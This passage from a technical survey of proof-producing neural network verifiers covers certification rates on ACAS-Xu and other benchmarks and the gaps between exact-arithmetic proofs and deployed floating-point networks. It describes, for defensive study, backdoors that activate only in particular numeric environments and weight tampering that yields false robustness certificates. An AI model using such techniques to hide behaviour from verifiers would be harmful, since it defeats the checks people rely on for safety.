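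PANDA's guarantee is also weaker than that of a Farkas vector checked exactly. PANDA converts all numbers to integers, with 14 bits in these tests, and proves a statement about the converted calculation. Zhong and colleagues found that this shifted the bounds by up to 6.3 percent for these three networks, but they did not prove that the original network is still robust. They mention that Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, accounts for this rounding but produces larger proofs more slowly. PANDA also uses CROWN without splits, so it cannot prove many properties that α,β-CROWN can. The tests included only inputs that CROWN had already certified.

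Queries about binarized networks, whose neurons have only two possible values, translate directly into logical formulas, so a SAT solver can provide the proof. Yang, Tan and colleagues adapted a solver and a proof checker for these networks. They report that the best earlier methods could fully certify only 62 percent of one set of queries and 4 percent of another.

### Proofs about a smaller network

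Some verifiers save time by replacing the network with a smaller one that allows every output of the original and possibly more. If no input makes this abstract network violate the property being verified, the original satisfies the property too. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, proposes a two-part proof for this method. The first part shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original, and the second shows that the query on the abstract network is UNSAT. Marabou can already produce the second part, so the new work concerns the first.

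The abstraction comes from CORA, a verification toolbox that removes neurons with similar ranges and replaces their combined effect with an interval. In the paper's example, three neurons have output ranges of [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and they feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −5·0.11 = −0.55 and −5·0.09 = −0.45. The abstract network has an output bias anywhere in [−0.55, −0.45] in place of the three neurons. Marabou can represent this bias as a pair of inequalities or as an additional input with that range.

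To check the first part, a program needs the original query and the abstract network. It confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged, recomputes the ranges of the removed neurons and checks the interval. It does not have to decide which neurons to merge, and it can calculate exactly.

A slip in the paper shows why this check is useful. Its translation of the example for Marabou gives the bias as [−0.05, 0.45]. When every input is 1, the two remaining neurons contribute 0.7, so the abstract output would lie between 0.65 and 1.15. The original network outputs 0.2, which is outside that range, so a proof that the abstract network is safe would not show that the original is safe. With the correct interval, the abstract output lies between 0.15 and 0.25, which includes 0.2.

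Elboher and colleagues combine the two proofs in a loop:

1. Build a small abstract network.
2. Verify it without producing a proof.
3. If the verifier finds a bad input, run it on the original network. If the original misbehaves too, return SAT.
4. If the verifier answers UNSAT, try to produce both parts of the proof. If this succeeds, return UNSAT with the proof.
5. Otherwise, make the abstract network more precise, for example by restoring some of the merged neurons, and go back to step 2.

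Because the loop produces proofs only after an UNSAT answer, any fast verifier can do the searches in step 2, even one that cannot write proofs. Marabou then has to re-solve only the final abstract query.

Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs, since a smaller network has fewer neurons to split on and shorter Farkas vectors. They describe the work as in progress and report no implementation or measurements. The saving is uncertain because an interval discards the connection between the merged neurons and the input. Wide intervals lead to bad inputs that exist only in the abstract network, and each one makes the loop restore more neurons. If it has to restore nearly all of them, the proof will be about as long as an ordinary one, plus the length of the proof of the abstraction.

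## What certification rates on ACAS-Xu and other benchmarks show

A certification rate is the share of a verifier's UNSAT answers for which the checker accepts a complete proof. Researchers have measured it most often on ACAS-Xu. The published rates are high, but they depend heavily on which answers the denominator includes. For one ACAS-Xu run, the rate is 43, 73 or 100 percent, depending on that choice.

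### The ACAS-Xu networks and their properties

ACAS-Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), engineers first proposed small neural networks for this family of systems to replace lookup tables that took up several gigabytes.

ACAS-Xu has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Network (2, 9) covers the second advisory and the ninth time value. All 45 have the same shape, with 300 ReLU neurons. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

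The experiments use four properties from the work on Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor:

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| 2 | The intruder is far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" does not get the highest score |
| 3 | The intruder is directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score |
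| 4 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft | "Clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score |

Four properties on 45 networks make 180 queries. In the PICID experiments, Isac and colleagues also ran NeuralSAT, which answered all 180, 45 as SAT and 135 as UNSAT. If those answers are right, any tool could produce at most 135 UNSAT proofs on this set.

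### The 2022 experiment

When Isac and colleagues first added proofs to Marabou in 2022, they tested it on these 180 queries. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected the vectors at 77 of those leaves. It accepted every leaf in 97 proofs. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many more. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query has some built-in numerical problem, such as very small coefficients.

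The SMT solver cvc5 took a total of less than 26 minutes to confirm that all 77 failed leaves were UNSAT. Isac and colleagues later tried cvc5 on complete ACAS-Xu queries, but it solved none within two hours.

In their conference slides, they conclude that all of Marabou's answers were correct, even for queries whose proofs were not. For the 16 queries with failed leaves, that conclusion depends on cvc5 as well as the checker. They report cvc5's answers without checked proofs, so the certification rate is 97 out of 113.

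Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7 percent slower on average. This figure does not seem to include the slowdown from turning off some of Marabou's bound-tightening components, and that slowdown may be much larger.

Isac and colleagues write that proof checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third of the solving time or about two thirds. The first reading is more likely, since they also describe checking as usually considerably faster than solving. It also better fits their 2025 measurements, in which checking took about a quarter as long as solving. This comparison is rough because their average solving time includes SAT queries, which have no proof to check.

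### Counting leaves or counting queries

The same 77 failures give two very different success rates:

| Unit | Accepted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | about 1,460,000 | about 1,460,000 (77 rejected) | 99.995% |
| Queries | 97 | 113 | 86% |

Both are correct, but only the second is a certification rate. A bad input could be in any leaf, so one failed leaf leaves the whole query unproved. Proofs average about 13,000 leaves each, so even a very rare failure has many chances to occur.

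The failures were also concentrated in a few queries. There were 77 failures in 113 queries, or 0.68 per query. Suppose that every proof had the same number of leaves and that each leaf had the same small chance of failing, independently of the others. The number of failures in a proof would then follow a Poisson distribution, and the share of proofs with no failures would be

e^(−0.68) ≈ 0.51.

That would be about 57 clean proofs, but the experiment had 97.

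Proof trees differ greatly in size, and this alone could explain why some proofs have failed leaves and others don't, even if no query is numerically harder than the rest. If each leaf fails with probability p, a proof with n leaves has no failed leaves with probability about e^(−pn). In this experiment p is about 0.000053, or one leaf in 19,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the proofs had 1,000 leaves each and the other 13 shared the remaining 1.36 million, or about 105,000 each. Each small proof would have a 95 percent chance of being clean, and each large one less than a 1 percent chance. The expected number of clean proofs would be 95, almost exactly what Isac and colleagues found, even though every leaf was equally likely to fail. Uneven sizes always raise the expected share of clean proofs above 51 percent, because e^(−pn) is convex.

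Telling the two explanations apart would require the number of leaves and failures in each proof. If some queries had failures only because their trees were bigger, their failure rate per leaf would be about the same as elsewhere.

Later experiments provide better evidence that at least one query really is difficult. In 2025, one ACAS-Xu query either produced a proof that failed the check or ran out of memory, depending on the version of the method. In the PICID experiments, only one ACAS-Xu query had a flawed proof, and Isac and colleagues describe it as the unstable query they already knew about. Chance rounding errors would probably have affected different queries in different programs. The other 15 queries had no failures in the later runs, although the later versions may not have solved some of them.

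### PICID's results on four benchmarks

The PICID experiments cover more kinds of network, and their check is stricter because Carcara uses exact arithmetic. Besides ACAS-Xu, the benchmarks are Cersyve (control systems, 64 to 198 neurons), SafeNLP (text classifiers, 128 neurons) and MNIST-FC (digit classifiers, 512 or 1,024 neurons). The time limit was 90 minutes per query on ACAS-Xu and MNIST-FC and 30 minutes on the other two. Isac and colleagues ran PICID without parallel workers and with 16 cores.

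| Benchmark and version | Queries | SAT | UNSAT | Proof accepted | Proof with holes | Proof invalid | Check unfinished | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu, sequential | 180 | 42 | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS-Xu, parallel | 180 | 45 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve, sequential | 20 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cersyve, parallel | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
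| SafeNLP, sequential | 1,080 | 620 | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SafeNLP, parallel | 1,080 | 632 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST-FC, sequential | 540 | 25 | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| MNIST-FC, parallel | 540 | 54 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All four, sequential | 1,820 | 697 | 558 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 54 |
| All four, parallel | 1,820 | 741 | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

Isac and colleagues report that PICID generated valid proofs in more than 99 percent of cases. This matches the table if the cases are the proofs that Carcara finished checking, of which 500 out of 504 were valid for the sequential version and 527 out of 532 for the parallel one. As a share of all UNSAT answers, valid proofs make up 90 percent for the sequential version and 88 percent for the parallel one.

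Acceptance rates also differ widely between benchmarks, which is not visible in the combined figure. SafeNLP and MNIST-FC supply four fifths of the accepted proofs, and Carcara found no flawed proofs on either. On Cersyve, it accepted only five of eight proofs from the sequential version and six of ten from the parallel version. Cersyve has so few queries that it barely affects the total. If each benchmark counted equally, the sequential version's rate among finished checks would be 90 percent instead of 99.

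Isac and colleagues attribute the problems on Cersyve to numerical instability. Size does not explain them, because the Cersyve networks are smaller than those in ACAS-Xu. The instability also affected the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs. Carcara accepted five of that version's seven Cersyve proofs and found holes in the other two.

The detailed format makes checking slow on some benchmarks. On ACAS-Xu, the sequential version took 631 seconds on average to reach an UNSAT answer, and Carcara took 503 seconds to check the proof. With 16 cores, the averages were 618 seconds for solving and 1,014 for checking. On MNIST-FC, however, the sequential version's proofs took 367 seconds to find and 18 to check.

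### Flawed proofs and wrong answers

If cvc5 was correct, none of the flawed proofs from 2022 belonged to a wrong answer, but a flawed proof on the Cersyve benchmark did. PICID answered UNSAT on a query for which Marabou reported SAT. PICID's proof left some cases unproved, and Carcara accepted every other step, so any counterexample had to be in one of those cases. The developers therefore knew from the proof where to look for the mistake.

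The holes alone did not show that the answer was wrong, since that requires a bad input. But with proofs, somebody using only PICID would have had just a handful of suspicious answers to investigate, rather than hundreds with no reason to doubt this one more than the others.

Carcara rejected two other Cersyve proofs as invalid, both for queries that PICID answered UNSAT and Marabou did not. The rejections mean that the proofs contain errors, but the UNSAT answers could still be correct. One likely explanation is that some vectors passed PICID's rounded test and then failed in exact arithmetic.

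The certification rate can therefore understate the verifier's accuracy. In 2022, the rate was 86 percent, although the evidence suggests that all 113 UNSAT answers were correct. The 16 flawed proofs that year were all harmless rounding problems, but this was not true of the flawed proofs on Cersyve.

### The choice of denominator

ACAS-Xu shows how much a certification rate depends on its denominator, because several tools have results on it and the number of UNSAT queries is probably known. The table below uses the 135 UNSAT queries from NeuralSAT's run.

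| | Marabou, 2022 | PICID, sequential | PICID, parallel | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT answers | 113 | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Accepted proofs | 97 | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Share of finished checks | 86% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of all UNSAT answers | 86% | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Share of the 135 UNSAT queries | 72% | 70% | 73% | 43% |

NeuralSAT has the highest rate in the first comparison and the lowest in the other two. Its checker accepted all 58 proofs that it finished checking but ran out of time or memory on another 22, so it accepted 73 percent of the 80 proofs that NeuralSAT produced. Another 55 answers had no proof.

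The columns do not rank the tools fairly because the proofs and checkers differ. NeuralSAT's proofs record only the splits, and its checker solves the leaves again with a solver that uses rounded arithmetic. The 2022 run also used different limits from the 2026 runs. The last row is still useful because its denominator does not depend on which queries each tool solved.

Adding parallel workers let PICID answer UNSAT on 15 more ACAS-Xu queries, but only four more proofs passed checking. Carcara ran out of time or memory on the other 11, so the certification rate over all UNSAT answers fell from 99 to 89 percent. A tool can thus get a lower rate by attempting harder problems. Isac and colleagues suspect that duplicated steps from the separate workers slow down the checking.

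The certification rate excludes queries that the verifier never solves. PICID's parallel version found 45 bad inputs on ACAS-Xu, as many as NeuralSAT, so the 25 queries it left unsolved are probably all UNSAT. On MNIST-FC, the sequential version had a perfect record on finished checks, but that record excludes the 306 of 540 queries it left unsolved.

Marabou and PICID write no proof when they answer UNSAT during preprocessing. This happened on eight MNIST-FC queries and on 46 SafeNLP queries, which were 19 percent of the sequential version's UNSAT answers on SafeNLP. These may be the easiest queries, but their answers remain unchecked. Excluding them from the denominator raises the SafeNLP certification rate from 81 to 100 percent.

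A verifier can raise its certification rate by using only methods it can write proofs for, but this can make it slower. PICID does not use the symbolic bounding methods that make the leading verifiers fast, because it is difficult to produce proofs of those methods' results. On the ACAS-Xu queries that all the tools solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average to answer UNSAT, and the sequential version of PICID took 226. Writing proofs in the standard format, Alethe, also reduced the number of ACAS-Xu queries on which Marabou answered UNSAT, from 87 with its own format to 82.

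Researchers often leave the largest networks or proofs out of their tests. The MNIST-FC benchmark has three network sizes, and the PICID experiments used only the two smaller ones. The verified Imandra checker accepted every proof it received, but a size limit in the test meant that it received only 90 percent of the proofs Marabou had produced. The limit may have been necessary, but large proofs have more leaves in which something can go wrong.

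PICID cannot yet handle "or" in a property, so Isac and colleagues split each MNIST-FC robustness query into nine, one for each wrong digit. The 540 queries come from only 60 original ones, and the 201 proofs accepted from the sequential version can certify at most 22 of those 60. The number could be much lower, because if there is a counterexample for one wrong digit, proofs for the other eight cannot certify the original query.

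### What a rate means for a new query

The benchmark results can help an engineer estimate how likely PICID is to produce an acceptable proof for a new network, but only if the new query resembles those in the benchmarks.

Even for similar queries, a small benchmark gives only a rough estimate of the acceptance rate. If the eight Cersyve proofs from the sequential version were a random sample, five acceptances would be consistent with a true rate of about 24 to 91 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For the 113 proofs from 2022, the range is about 78 to 91 percent. Carcara accepted all 201 MNIST-FC proofs, but the true share of flawed proofs could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

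These ranges are probably too narrow, since benchmark queries are not a random sample. The ACAS-Xu networks all do the same job and have the same shape, and the experiments test the same four properties on each. A network that causes numerical trouble for property 3 may well cause it for property 4 too, so the 180 queries provide less information than 180 unrelated ones would.

The size of the search matters too. If the 2022 failure rate applied independently to every leaf, the chance of a clean proof would change as follows:

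| Leaves in the proof | Chance that every leaf passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 13,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% |

For a proof with 13,000 leaves to pass 99 percent of the time, only about one leaf in 1.3 million could fail, instead of one in 19,000. This calculation assumes that leaves fail independently, which may not have been true of the actual failures, so it is not a forecast for any particular network. But it shows why a rate from small proof trees should not be applied to large ones.

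Once the engineer has run the query, the benchmark rate matters much less. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the query is UNSAT even if the verifier fails on most other queries. Without an accepted proof, the answer may still be correct, but the engineer has to rely on the verifier or find other evidence, even if the rate on other queries is 99 percent. The rate is mainly useful for planning, for example to estimate how often somebody will have to send failed leaves to cvc5 or give the checker more memory.

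### What researchers should report

A percentage alone is not enough to compare two proof-producing verifiers. A useful report would include:

- The number of original queries, how the researchers chose them, and any that they removed or divided.
- The numbers of SAT, UNSAT and unsolved queries for each benchmark separately.
- The number of UNSAT answers with an accepted proof, a proof with holes, an invalid proof, an unfinished check or no proof. These five numbers should add up to all the UNSAT answers.
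- The number of leaves in each proof and the number that failed, so that readers can tell whether failures are concentrated in particular queries or just in large trees.
- The time and memory limits for both the verifier and the checker, and whether the checker uses exact arithmetic.
- The features that the researchers turned off to produce proofs, with the number of queries the verifier solves when those features are on.
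- The result of investigating each flawed proof, including whether another tool found a bad input or proved the failed part.

On ACAS-Xu, the parallel version of PICID answered SAT on 45 queries and UNSAT on 110, and left 25 unsolved. Of the 110 UNSAT answers, 98 had accepted proofs, one had a proof with holes, and 11 had proofs that Carcara could not finish checking.

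## What an accepted proof leaves open about the running system

If a checker with a soundness theorem like Imandra's accepts a proof for every UNSAT answer, then no real numbers satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints in any of the proof files. But an engineer who installs the network needs to know how a program behaves on a particular chip with real sensors. Several assumptions connect the proof to that program, and any of them can be false while the proof remains correct.

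### Which network is running

The proof applies to the running system only if the system loads the same network file that the verifier read. All 45 ACAS-Xu networks have the same shape, so a program that loaded network (3, 9) instead of (2, 9) would run without an error message. A team might also retrain a network after verifying it and keep the old proof.

The proof can include a cryptographic hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The program can compare this hash with the hash of the file it is about to load, which prevents most mix-ups between the verified network and the one that runs.

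The hash identifies the file but not the calculation that the computer performs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that machine learning frameworks may fuse layers to save time, and that some choose a convolution algorithm at run time. If the network runs on another company's server, the user also can't see which file the server loaded. *TAO* (2025) proposes a protocol for this case. It accepts a result if each operation is within a set rounding tolerance, and it narrows any dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to recheck. The protocol can show that the provider ran the agreed network, but not that the network is safe.

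### Rounding in the deployed network

A Farkas proof establishes a property in real arithmetic, but most deployed networks use 32-bit floating point, where that property can fail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

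Jia and Rinard were the first to use this kind of discrepancy to refute a verifier's robustness claims. They worked with MIPVerify and two small image classifiers:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth or less changed the answer.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change to the image that left the correct class with almost the smallest possible lead.
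3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding in the running network gave another class the higher score.

Researchers tried the attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

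MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so these results do not separate the verifier's errors from the network's. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoided the verifier's rounding errors by attacking the robustness checker of Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions and has been proved correct. He still found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, but only for changes to the image of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the distances normally used to test these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, he found none for ordinary test images.

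That changed when Murray tampered with the weights of a digit classifier. He added one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so the neurons lose fine detail and the errors add up in the output. The checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certified images. These figures are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering.

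### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They added small detectors to a digit classifier. In certain computing environments, these detectors switch on a backdoor, whatever the input image.

A correct proof that a network is robust in exact arithmetic can exist even if the network fails in 32-bit arithmetic, and a sound checker should accept that proof. One such network has a backdoor that turns on when ω + 1 − ω evaluates to 0, where ω is 2²⁴. The result is 1 in exact and 64-bit arithmetic, so the backdoor stays off, but it is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64 bits and 0.11 percent in 32 bits.

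Other detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. In that order the result is 512, but if ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments they tried set off this backdoor. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use.

Another of these detectors made the network's accuracy depend on how many images it processed at once. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network classified 0.11 percent of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent in batches of ten. This backdoor is also active in exact arithmetic, so no valid proof of robustness exists, and an exact checker would help.

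Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the batch-dependent backdoor but missed the precision backdoor and the backdoor with 512 ones.

Only someone who controls the weights can carry out these attacks, so a company has more reason to worry about a network downloaded from a stranger than about one it trained itself. Murray found no counterexamples at normal distances, which is reassuring for a company that trains its own networks, though the result covers only three networks.

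### Proofs that allow for rounding

Verifying slightly more than necessary, for example by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not reliably compensate for floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard argue that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough, and that an attacker can build a network that magnifies the errors.

A margin does work if it comes from a proved limit on the rounding error. Murray calculates such a limit for every input within the permitted distance and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. His method rejected every false certificate he had found. The table shows the percentage of test cases it certified. The last column also uses measurements from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic.

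| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

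The same idea could work with Farkas proofs. In ACAS-Xu property 3, the bad behaviour is that "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most e anywhere in the input range. If "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score on the chip, its exact score is at most 2e above each of the other exact scores. The engineer can therefore use the verifier to check whether any input meets this looser condition. A proof that no input does also covers the rounded network, provided that the bound e is proved too. Marabou does not currently do this. Murray lists Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

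Another option is to verify the program itself, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 percent and a wrong one for 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Integer networks avoid much of the problem because the order of addition doesn't matter if the numbers stay in range. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for floating point. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/8, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/64. As long as the accumulated error is below 1/128, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/64 removes it. The network has to be trained or converted to work with such coarse numbers, and the verifier has to model the conversion.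 Existing methods for integer networks mostly use integer programming or SMT solvers that work on individual bits, so Marabou's proofs could not be used unchanged.

An engineer can also fix the order of operations on the chip. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules is then sound for the running network. But most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which does not specify the order of operations, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. Making results exactly repeatable also takes engineering work and slows the network down, according to *TAO*.

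### From the network file to the equations

Even on a chip that calculated exactly, the proof would be about the wrong function if the verifier misread the file. The ONNX format does not formally define its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution in one sentence, saying that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

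A proof may not hold for the deployed program if the verifier pads the input differently. Suppose a layer adds each pixel in a row to its two neighbours, and all pixels lie between 0 and 1. The first pixel has no left neighbour, so the layer needs a value to use in its place. If the verifier uses 0, the first sum is at most 2, and the verifier can prove that it never reaches 2.5. If the deployed program repeats the edge pixel instead, the first sum is 3 for a row of ones. *TorchLean* lists padding among the common sources of such mismatches, along with the order of a tensor's dimensions, number types and the preparation of input data. Exporting a network can also lose parts of it, because some exporters record only the operations used in one particular run.

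A checker can reduce this risk by building the equations from the network file. This takes little code for a fully connected ReLU network, but convolution and other layer types need more code and an agreed definition. *TorchLean* removes this translation step for networks written in Lean by using a single definition.

Marabou's preprocessing creates another gap, because it simplifies the equations before proof recording starts. The verifier could close this gap by recording each simplification in the proof. In the toy query, the first neuron is always active, so preprocessing could replace several equations with b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. Two steps from PICID's example proofs would justify this change. The list of multipliers (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) gives the same equation with an extra term −2·a1, and the lemma that a1 is 0 removes that term.

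With such a list for every simplified row, the checker can also convert later Farkas vectors. It multiplies each list by the vector's entry for that row and adds the results to get a vector for the original equations. The same lists would supply the missing proof when preprocessing alone settles a query, as it did for some queries that Desmartin and colleagues ran.

### What the property leaves out

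A correct proof can establish a property that is too weak. Robustness, for example, means that small changes to the input don't change the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. On the HIGGS data, the exact-arithmetic check certified 82.88 percent of 500,000 test cases as robust, but only 62.69 percent were both robust and correctly classified. The remaining certified cases, about 100,000, were misclassified.

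ACAS-Xu property 3 has a similar weakness. It rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any of the four turns. If the system kept alternating between equally strong left and right turns, every answer would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would fly more or less straight towards the intruder.

The property covers one evaluation of one network, but a collision develops over many evaluations. The aircraft turns, the intruder moves, and the new advisory and the remaining time determine which of the 45 networks runs next. To prove that the two aircraft stay apart, an engineer also needs equations for their motion, limits on sensor errors and assumptions about how quickly the aircraft responds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a separate verification problem with its own tools, such as NNV and Verisig, and its own category in an annual competition.

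They divide the argument for a complete system into three steps:

- The network has the property that the verifier checked.
- Any network with that property gives correct advice once the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs is included.
- Any component that gives correct advice keeps the whole system safe.

An UNSAT proof covers only the network, and the surrounding code can still fail. If the network expects distances in feet and the sensor reports metres, an intruder 1,500 feet away appears to be 457 feet away, and the proof may not cover that distance.

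Properties also tend to cover a small part of the input space. A property that limits each of five inputs to a tenth of its range covers one part in 100,000 of that space. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties, and the proof experiments used four. None of those four covers an intruder approaching from the side at close range. For images, there is usually no precise description of all the inputs the network should handle, so researchers verify small regions around known examples, and a new photograph may lie outside all of them.

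### The size of networks with checked proofs

The networks with checked proofs are small compared with many that companies use. The table gives the largest network in each set of experiments.

| Type of evidence | Largest network |
|---|---|
| Proofs accepted by the verified Imandra checker | 137 ReLU neurons |
| Marabou's proofs for ACAS-Xu | 300 ReLU neurons, about 13,000 weights |
| PICID's proofs, checked by Carcara | 1,024 neurons |
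| Marabou's minimized proofs, checked by its own C++ checker | 1,750 neurons |
| Records of case splits, with Gurobi solving the leaves again | 3,920 neurons; up to 1.7 million parameters |
| Verifiers that give no proof, on robustness queries | More than 1 million neurons (Manino and colleagues) |
| Robustness checks based on a limit to how fast scores change | Models with billions of parameters (Murray) |

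A model with a billion parameters has about 77,000 parameters for every weight in an ACAS-Xu network. Large language models are also difficult to verify because they use functions such as softmax, which, like sigmoid and tanh, has no linear pieces to split on.

This matters less for control systems, where a small network may be enough. The robot controller in the Imandra tests had only 32 ReLU neurons. For a large image or language model, a user would have to verify a small component, accept weaker evidence, or do without a proof.

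### Why the proof is still useful

All these gaps also exist when a verifier returns UNSAT without a proof, but then the user has to trust the verifier's search as well. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA shows that this trust can be misplaced. An accepted proof removes that source of error and doesn't make the other gaps worse.

An accepted proof also makes the remaining assumptions explicit. The soundness theorem of Desmartin and colleagues lists its assumptions, so readers can check each one against the network file. A bare UNSAT answer depends on the same assumptions, but the user may have no way to inspect them.

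People may hear "verified" and stop testing, which would be risky. The program that produced Murray's false certificates had a valid formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that the network calculated exactly. Tobler and colleagues had themselves pointed out this assumption.

A proof also makes testing more informative. If the deployed network gives a bad output on an input that the proof covers, the engineer can run the original network file on that input in exact arithmetic. If the output is still bad, the equations in the proof do not match the file, or somebody wrote the property incorrectly. If the output is good, the cause is rounding, a different network file or a fault in the software that runs the network. Comparing the files' hashes is a quick way to check whether the files differ. Without the proof, the engineer would also have to search the verifier's tens of thousands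 of lines of code for a bug.
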